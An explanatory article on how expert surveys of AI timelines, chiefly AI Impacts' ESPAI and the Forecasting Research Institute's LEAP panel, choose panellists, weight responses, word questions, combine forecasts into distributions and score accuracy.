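# Expert surveys of AI timelines: how a panel's forecasts are combined and why they are shown as a spread

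## What a survey of AI timelines asks and what it reports

An expert survey of AI timelines asks a panel of people with relevant knowledge when artificial intelligence will reach stated capabilities. A person's "timeline" is their expectation of when that will happen. Panellists can include machine-learning researchers, economists, industry staff and sometimes people with a strong record in forecasting. Since nobody knows the date, they usually answer in probabilities, and the survey's organisers combine the answers into one forecast. Other people tend to quote that forecast as a single year, which leaves out most of what the panel answered.

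No established method exists for predicting the future of AI well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) places surveys among several noisy methods, alongside extrapolating trends, comparing AI with similar past events and building economic models. AI researchers know the technology and have watched it progress, but they are not trained forecasters and may know little about the economics or politics that also affect the pace of progress. Grace and colleagues therefore treat the researchers' predictions as one piece of evidence and warn against reading them as a reliable guide.

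AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among authors who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

### One question, as a respondent sees it

The best-known ESPAI question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks that inherently favour humans, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The instructions add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the relevant date is when machines could do the work, whether or not any employer uses them.

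The survey then asks each respondent for three numbers. Half of the respondents see three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years from now the probability that HLMI is feasible will reach each one. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible by each date. Both versions give AI Impacts three pairs of a year and a probability for every person.

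Other respondents answer questions about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. They too are instructed to consider feasibility, not deployment. This instruction is easy to miss, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contradicts it by saying that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". In 2023 AI Impacts received 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, and the panel put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two milestones look nearly the same.

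### From three numbers to a distribution

Suppose a respondent named Ada answers the HLMI question in 2026. She gives a 25% chance that HLMI will arrive by the end of 2030, 25% that it will arrive from 2031 to 2045, 25% that it will arrive from 2046 to 2060, and 25% that it will arrive later or never. Her answer is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible outcomes.

Adding up Ada's shares from the earliest date gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. A quantile is the year when the curve reaches a given probability. Ada's 25% quantile is 2030, her 50% quantile, or median, is 2045, and her 75% quantile is 2060. Her interquartile range runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, 2030 to 2060, and holds the middle half of her probability.

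Ada thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never, so she is not predicting that it will arrive in that year. She would be only mildly surprised if it arrived in 2032 or 2058.

Terms such as "median" and "interquartile range" can describe either one respondent's forecast or a list of answers from several respondents, which causes much confusion. Suppose five respondents give 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100 as the years when their forecast probability reaches 50%. The median is 2045, the middle answer. "The median expert says 2045" is shorthand for this and doesn't refer to a particular person. The average is 2054, because the one late answer pulls it up. The interquartile range, 2035 to 2060, measures how far apart the five people's answers are, not how sure each person is.

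AI Impacts draws a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, then averages the curves to get its published result. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The curve for FAOL reached those levels in 2037 and 2116. The main chart in Grace and colleagues marks the 50% year of each milestone with a dot or square and draws a bar from the 25% year to the 75% year. News reports usually give only the 50% year and leave out the range.

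### Two kinds of spread

A wide bar can result from each expert's uncertainty or from disagreement between experts. For example, two panels might each consist of only Ada and her colleague Ben. On the first panel, they agree and are both very unsure. On the second, Ada is certain that HLMI will come by 2045, and Ben is certain that it will not.

| Panel | Respondent | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
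|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | Ada | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| | Ben | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| | Average | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| They disagree | Ada | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| | Ben | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| | Average | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The two panels have the same averages at all three dates and the same interquartile range, 2030 to 2060. On the panel that agrees, the whole range comes from within-expert uncertainty, the width of a single expert's range. On the panel that disagrees, most of it comes from between-expert disagreement, the distance between different experts' answers. Anyone who sees only the average cannot tell the panels apart. This matters in practice because only the disagreeing panel has two people with opposite views who could be asked for their reasons.

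In its summary of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts plots a sample of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the average and notes that individuals disagreed a lot. Respondents seem to see less disagreement. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% chose "Not much", 46% "A moderate amount" and 10% "A lot".

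Some polls record how much researchers disagree but not how uncertain each one is. In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and offered them brackets of years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. A researcher who ticked "three to five years" may have been nearly sure or may have been guessing, and the form had no place to record which. The three numbers in an ESPAI answer are meant to record that uncertainty.

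### The headline year since 2012

The direct forerunner of ESPAI is a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Later papers often cite the date without the probability. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), for instance, states that the median expert "placed the advent of human-level AI around 2040-2050", without mentioning that this was the 50% date or that the panel's 90% date was at least 25 years later.

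Müller and Bostrom used a different questionnaire and surveyed a different panel, so their dates should not be plotted on the same line as ESPAI's. The ESPAI series has four data points.

| Survey year | Respondents | Year at which HLMI reaches 50% | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

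The 2022 survey has two values because AI Impacts first reported 2059, then recalculated the figure as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Since such small changes can move the headline figure by a year, it is not precise to the year.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed from 2016 to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts changed much less for the nearer, more concrete milestones that one would expect on the way to HLMI. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and the 50% date for these moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the 32, it moved later. The 2023 survey also drew its panel from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on opinion.

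AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own list of surveys shows that the 2023 one had 1,198 more respondents. As a result of the delay, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited 2047 as the most recent result from a large expert survey in early 2026, more than a year after the panel had given a date of 2042. The 2042 date itself reflects opinion at the end of 2024. The FAOL date also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press article summarising the new results.

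ESPAI also includes questions that aren't about dates, such as the chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the average answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. The average is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. The interquartile range, from 1% to 25%, is of the list type and measures disagreement between people. About half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far in concluding from this range that the field cannot agree on anything.

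The panel split on the pace of development. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. The most widespread worry was that AI would make false information easier to spread, for example through deepfakes, which 83% considered a substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of powerful AI with badly set goals.

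### A panel that answers again and again

Each ESPAI survey draws on a new list of authors, so the headline year may change because researchers have changed their minds or because different researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, avoids much of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the general public.

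Many LEAP questions are about quantities that will be measurable within a few years. For example, experts forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The institute can later compare such forecasts with the outcome, but nobody can yet do this for a forecast of HLMI in 2042.

### From invitation to published curve

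Researchers make a number of decisions between the first email and the published year, and several of them can change the result. ESPAI proceeds as follows.

1. AI Impacts draws up a sampling frame, the list of people it could invite. For the 2024 survey this meant researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six venues (five conferences and one journal), and the invitations went to 19,874 email addresses.
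2. Some people reply, and AI Impacts removes those whom it invited by mistake. In 2024 there were 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained for the analysis.
3. Each respondent receives a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short. In 2023 a respondent saw four of the 39 specific tasks, so that each task collected around 250 forecasts. Chance also decides whether the respondent fills in years or probabilities, and that format stays the same throughout.
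4. For every milestone in the selection, the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
5. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each set of three pairs. This is a standard family of curves that begins at zero and can stretch far to the right, which suits an event that may be close or may take a century.
6. They average the individual curves into one pooled distribution, giving equal weight to the two formats.
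7. From the pooled curve they read the years at 10% and 50%, and the range from 25% to 75% that appears in the chart.

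## Choosing the panel and weighting its members

The sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its invitees, determines whose opinions the published forecast can represent. No later step can add the opinions of people who weren't invited. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to survey different groups, so they drew up very different lists.

### A whole field or a selected group

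AI Impacts wants to know what AI researchers in general think. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 20,000 people received the invitation and 2,778 took part. The answers of a doctoral student with one paper count as much as those of a famous professor. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace presents this simple selection rule as an advantage over less transparent judgments of who is an expert.

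The Forecasting Research Institute wants the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Turning that idea into a list of names takes far more judgment. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute began with separate searches for four professions:

- For computer scientists, it took the 200 most-cited authors in AI, another 100 highly cited authors in the early or middle part of their careers, and the first authors of the best-reviewed papers at two conferences.
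- For economists, it took much-cited authors on technology and growth, along with members of a standing panel of prominent American economists.
- For industry, it looked for core contributors to leading language models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- For policy, it picked up to five research staff at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

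The institute also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Each invitee could recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for like-minded friends to fill the panel. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. The first lists did not produce enough panellists, so the institute extended most of the lists.

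| Profession | People on the extended lists | Took part | Share | Panellists by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| All experts | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column is higher partly because some people had changed jobs and probably also because it includes panellists who joined through a recommendation. Of the 76 industry panellists, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Besides the 339 experts, the institute questions 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. It had invited 67 superforecasters, and nearly all accepted.

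The better panel depends on the question. The people who build AI systems are a natural choice for judging whether machines could do a task at all, and ESPAI reaches thousands of them. But how many working hours AI will assist in 2030 also depends on employers, prices and regulation. ESPAI excludes economists who don't publish at AI venues and engineers at AI companies who don't publish at all. LEAP includes both groups, but in small numbers. If ESPAI and LEAP give different dates, the difference in panels may explain it.

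### Who answers the invitation

Most people on either list never reply. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the result suffers from non-response bias. For an average, the size of the error follows from a short formula:

bias = share who did not reply × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

Suppose 15% reply and on average give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, while the 85% who didn't reply would have said 40%. The average over the whole list would be 41.5%, so the survey's figure is 8.5 points too high. If only 4% had replied, with the same gap in opinion, the error would be only slightly larger, at 9.6 points. A low response rate is therefore mainly a warning that the gap itself may be large, because when very few people reply, it is more likely that they had a special reason to do so.

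AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. LEAP's rate was lower, at 7%, but the institute was asking people to fill in a survey every month. To defend the 15% rate, AI Impacts cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

AI Impacts also compares its survey with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts complains that O'Donovan and colleagues chose their population in a way outsiders cannot follow, apparently threw out 20% of the completed questionnaires, and do not seem to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, and the first complaint may be too harsh, since *The Longitudinal Expert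 AI Panel* describes a rule for building the sampling frame, a literature search by publication classification codes. The last complaint matters most because, as the formula shows, the larger sample does not reduce non-response bias, and without a test for that bias nobody can tell whether the 4% who responded resemble the 96% who did not.

Organisers can make a gap less likely before any replies arrive. AI Impacts sends a pre-announcement and many reminders. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. It also paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute pays its experts $2,000 for twelve surveys over a year, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each. Both work out to roughly $200 an hour, which should attract some people who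 don't care much about the subject.

### Testing for non-response bias

Respondents who dislike a survey's questions might leave partway through, which could bias the results. AI Impacts can nearly rule this out for its 2023 survey, because 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. It also worked out a worst case for its question about human extinction. If the 5% who left were the least worried, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile. If the least worried 5% of the remainder had also skipped the question, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th. Both answers are 5%, the same as the published median.

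This reasoning fails for the people who never opened the survey. They make up 85% of the list, so if they would all have forecast earlier or later dates than the respondents did, the true median could take almost any value. The organisers need evidence about these people from outside the survey.

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up public information about many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, with two notable exceptions. One was women, who responded at about 66% of the overall rate. They were around 10% of the people on the list but only 6% to 7% of respondents. Even if women's average answer to a question differed from men's by 20 percentage points, including the missing women would move the overall average by less than one point.

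The other exception was people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia, who were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America, so a fully representative sample would have put HLMI somewhat earlier than 2047. The 2016 survey also had a bias in the other direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* points out that its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that people with these traits tended to expect HLMI sooner.

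Comparing demographic groups cannot show whether people replied because they care about the subject. AI Impacts approached this indirectly, by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole panel. AI Impacts argues that these respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk, so concerned people cannot be responsible for the 5%.

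The argument is good for that median but gives weaker support for the HLMI date. Someone who worries little about extinction can still be drawn to a survey on AI because they expect fast progress. Answers to risk questions also tend to bunch at round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so two groups can have the same median even if their answers otherwise differ a lot. An organiser who mainly wants a date should repeat the check with the date forecasts.

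The Forecasting Research Institute compared its respondents with its invitees too. The two groups were close in prominence and experience. Top-cited computer scientists on the panel averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited, and 50% of all respondents had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees. The groups differed much more in affiliation. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and includes many people worried about advanced AI, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the ten labs behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

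The institute defines ties to Effective Altruism broadly, so work on AI safety or past funding of a person's employer is enough. The doubling is still large, and the panel's own funding may have contributed to it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help create the panel. Open Philanthropy has long been a major funder of causes connected with Effective Altruism, so people in that network were probably more likely to know the institute and trust its invitation.

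A repeated survey can also lose people after the first round. The number of experts completing LEAP fell by 23% between the first and second surveys and by 4% between the second and third. Repeating a survey doesn't correct a skewed panel, and dropouts may skew it further. It is safest to measure a change of opinion by comparing only the people who answered both times. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, took a similar approach by going back to people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. More recently, LEAP repeated a question from its opening 2025 survey for the first time, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

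### Raking, step by step

If organisers know that a group is too large or too small among respondents, they can correct for it with weights. A respondent's weight is the number of people they count for. ESPAI gives everyone a weight of one. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts its experts' weights for eight traits: profession, years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab.

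Raking weights the experts to match the sampling frame on one trait at a time, and repeats the process until the totals for every trait fit. Matching all the traits at once would mean sorting people into cells, such as male economists aged 30 to 44 in Europe with a postgraduate degree, and weighting each cell to its size in the frame. The institute's categories would create 6,144 cells for 339 experts, so almost all would be empty.

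In a hypothetical panel of 100 respondents with LEAP's proportions, 8 work at top labs and 28 have ties to Effective Altruism. We assume that 2 people belong to both groups.

1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. Top-lab staff should count for 18% and not 8%, so each gets a weight of 0.18/0.08 = 2.25. The other 92 should count for 82%, so each gets 0.82/0.92 = 0.89.
3. With these weights, people with ties to Effective Altruism count for 27.7%. The target is 14%, so the analyst multiplies their weights by 14/27.7 = 0.51 and everyone else's by 86/72.3 = 1.19.
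4. The third step has disturbed the second, because most of the lab staff were in the group whose weights went up. They now count for 18.3%. The analyst multiplies their weights by 18/18.3 and adjusts the others to match.
5. The share with ties to Effective Altruism is now within a hundredth of a point of 14%. With more traits the analyst goes through all of them in turn, and repeats the cycle until the weights stop changing.

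A lab employee without ties to Effective Altruism has a weight of about 2.6, nearly six times that of someone with such ties who works elsewhere (about 0.45).

Unequal weights make a result noisier because it depends more heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise average. The statistician Leslie Kish's approximate formula for it is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. After step 2 this is 100² / (8 × 2.25² + 92 × 0.89²), or about 88, so correcting for lab employment alone has the same effect on precision as losing about 12 respondents. After step 5 the figure is about 81. Each further trait will usually lower it, which is a good reason to rake only on traits that could plausibly affect the answers.

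In the first LEAP survey, raking brought most traits closer to the frame.

| Trait | Frame | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

Raking that runs to completion matches every target exactly, but here the share with ties to Effective Altruism went slightly past its target, and the share with a postgraduate degree moved away from its target. Analysts often cap very large weights or lack information about some respondents, and either could explain these gaps. The gaps are small compared with the errors that the weighting removed.

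### How much the weights changed

The institute reports that reweighting left its headline conclusions unchanged. To test this, it calculated the median forecast for each question with and without weights, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they vary. In each of the first three surveys, the median shift for experts was zero. The largest downward shift was 0.38 standard deviations, and the largest upward shift 0.28.

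The median shift can be zero even when the weights change a good deal, because many people answer in round numbers. If a large group in the middle has answered 20%, the median may stay at 20%. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes shifts look small on questions where experts disagree widely. On the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, LEAP's figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between experts' central forecasts. A shift of 0.28 standard deviations would move that question's median of 18% by about 4 points. Most of the shifts were much smaller, so the institute's conclusion holds for its results as a whole, but it is worth looking up both medians for any single question that a policy depends on.

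Changing the groups' weights changes the result only if the groups give different answers. Suppose lab staff on average gave some event a 40% chance and everyone else 20%. Raising the lab staff's share from 8% to 18% would lift the average from 21.6% to 23.6%. The professions on LEAP's panel gave fairly similar answers. The institute compared them in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The groups are small enough that these comparisons could have missed moderate differences, as the institute acknowledges, but they would probably have detected very large ones.

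### What weights cannot repair

Weighting rests on the assumption that, within each group, the people who replied resemble those who did not. In LEAP this is most doubtful for industry, where only 3.5% of the people on the extended lists took part. If the lab employees who joined were mostly those who doubt their employers' predictions, giving each of them a weight of 2.25 would make the panel less representative of lab opinion, even though it corrected the share of lab staff. The institute can't weight by doubt about company predictions, because it doesn't know how common that doubt is among the people who stayed away. Its sample of the public has the same problem, although the institute weights it to match the United States population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, income, education and party. Most of the people in that sample had stood out for their effort in the institute's earlier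 projects, and weighting by traits such as age or income doesn't correct for that.

Raking also reproduces any faults in the frame. The institute hoped to list 550 technical staff from well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370, because its database had no contacts for several of the firms, including three of the ten largest. Employees of those firms are therefore missing from both the weighting targets and the panel. The frame is also 60% North American and 14% Asian, so a perfectly weighted panel would be too. A frame with more researchers educated in Asia might well produce an earlier HLMI date, since they have given earlier dates in every ESPAI survey that Grace and colleagues compared.

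Finally, some weights are a matter of choice. The institute gives each of its four professions a quarter of the total. This reduces the influence of policy experts, who were about a third of respondents, and raises that of industry staff, who were about a fifth. Weighting by the institute's own frame would have raised the industry share further, to 32% or 36% depending on which of its counts is used. Equal shares are easy to explain and prevent the longest list from dominating, but these professions are not equally common in any population, so the weighted median describes a panel the institute designed. Another organiser could reasonably give computer scientists half the weight on a technical question, or use performance weighting, which favours people whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. Readers can judge such choices only if the organiser also publishes the results for each profession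 and recalculates the headline figure under at least one other set of weights.

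## Wording the questions

Even a well-chosen panel can give dates decades apart for nearly the same event if the organisers word the question in two ways. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI means that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL means that they could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising because an occupation largely consists of tasks, so reaching HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

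If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL by any given year cannot be lower than the chance of HLMI by that year. The answers break this rule by a wide margin. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 data, before any curve fitting, and found these median answers:

| Median answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
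| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts put the two questions to different, randomly chosen groups of people, so nobody contradicted themselves. Random groups of this size should hold similar views, so the questions themselves are the likely cause of the gap. Surveys in other years also found large gaps, of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 and 56 years in 2024.

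### Why the two milestones drift apart

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answer about FAOL may be allowing for wars or other catastrophes that stop research.

Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. A rough calculation can assume that a disruption would rule out FAOL completely and is unrelated to how fast AI would otherwise progress. To explain the whole difference, respondents would then have to expect a disruption within 20 years with a probability of 1 − 12.3/34.7, or about 65%. Few people are likely to be that gloomy about the future of science, so the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

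The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. Before they reach the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Respondents have therefore just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate when they estimate when machines will be able to do all jobs. People asked about HLMI don't answer these questions first, and may have more ordinary tasks in mind.

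Respondents may also interpret the wording differently from one another. While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues got the impression that people might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or might assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Adamczewski's analysis fits this idea. The FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, while the HLMI answers never split so sharply. Two readings of the question could produce this pattern, but so could sharp disagreement among experts who read it the same way.

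An organiser can test these explanations separately by changing one thing at a time. Half of the FAOL group, chosen at random, could answer before seeing the four occupations, and another random half could receive the sentence about undisrupted science. The only drawback is some loss of precision, since each version gets fewer answers. Until someone runs the test, both dates deserve equal prominence. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI date has circulated far more widely, which is one reason he merges the two into a single forecast.

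The definition of "feasible" also varies within the survey. For the 39 specific tasks, it means that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. HLMI instead requires that machines can already do the work. In 2023 the panel expected machines to solve long-standing problems in mathematics by 2050, three years after its date for HLMI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve those problems. But it is worth checking the definitions before charting such dates together as successive stages of progress.

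### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Half of ESPAI's respondents give years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) and half give probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format). Answers in both formats are points on a respondent's cumulative probability curve, so a perfectly consistent person would produce the same curve either way.

Forecasts differ depending on whether respondents are asked for the chance of an event by a given year (fixed years) or the year by which it reaches a given chance (fixed probabilities). Adamczewski's example is the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median chance that machines could do this job by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities format, 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier as the year for a 50% chance, whereas about half would have done so if the formats agreed. The formats differ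 even more further ahead. The median chance by 2073 was 90%, but the great majority of people asked to name a year for a 90% chance chose an earlier one.

For HLMI, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away with the fixed-years format. An organiser who used only one format would have published either 2040 or 2057 instead of the combined date of 2047. This 17-year gap is larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because even the later 2023 result, at 34 years, is closer than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

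Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. Giving the two formats equal weight is a reasonable compromise, but no evidence shows that the correct date lies halfway between their results. The mix of formats should at least stay the same from one survey to the next, since a change in the mix would look like a change of opinion. Publishing the result for each format separately also helps.

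Another weakness of the fixed-probabilities format is that someone who thinks FAOL has only an 80% chance of ever happening cannot name a year for the 90% mark. The average answer for that mark was about a million years, so some respondents seem to have typed enormous numbers instead. In the fixed-years format, the same person can give 80% or less for every date. Organisers who prefer to ask for years should add a box for "never".

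### Questions that someone can check

In most LEAP questions, the Forecasting Research Institute fixes a date and asks how large some measurable quantity will be by then, instead of asking about a milestone such as HLMI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, panellists usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the quantity. For the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median answers for these quantiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. The survey software rejects answers that are out of order, such as a 25% quantile above the 50% quantile. For yes-or-no events, panellists give a probability.

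Each question comes with background information and, where possible, a baseline, which is the most recent known value. Without a baseline, panellists who agree about the future might give different forecasts only because they start from different ideas of the present. But the baseline has to be right. For the question on working hours, panellists saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the value panellists saw but only a little over four times the revised one. If they reasoned in multiples of the baseline, the later figure would have led them to forecast a higher share.

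A question about employment contained a smaller error. Its table of blue-collar jobs gave the total for May 2024 as 4.53 million, which was the white-collar total, instead of 4.18 million. The growth rate printed below the table, 2.67%, was correct, but the printed totals implied 11%, so a panellist who noticed the mismatch had to guess which number to trust.

Resolution criteria set out in advance what counts as the outcome. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems, LEAP panellists forecast the highest score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The scores will come mainly from Epoch AI's own reports. If Epoch AI changes the problems beyond adding a harder tier, the institute will pay for a test on the original version from April 2025. If no credible reports exist, it will decide with the help of at least three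 experts from outside the panel. It may also adjust or disqualify a score if the problems were in a model's training data. Much can happen to a benchmark in five years, and panellists shouldn't have to forecast how the organisers will respond.

People can misunderstand a question even when its criteria are good. LEAP's third survey included a question about the share of lesson time in which American school pupils would use AI tutoring or teaching tools. The institute had vetted its questions extensively but left this one out of the analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

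### Paying people to say what they believe

Once a question has a checkable outcome, the organiser can reward accuracy, but a badly chosen reward encourages forecasters to misstate their beliefs. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting exactly what they believe.

LEAP scores forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better.

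- If she reports 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- If she reports 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.
- If she reports 50%, she can also expect 0.25.

A forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she believes, because the institute squares her error. Without the squaring, if she believed an event was 70% likely, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

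Quantiles need a lopsided penalty. At the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. If Ada answers 9% and the outcome is 5%, her penalty is 3. If the outcome is 13%, it is 1. Because the penalty per point is three times as large when she is too high, her best answer is the value with three times as much probability above it as below, which is her true 25% quantile. At the 75% quantile the two penalties are swapped, and at the median they are equal.

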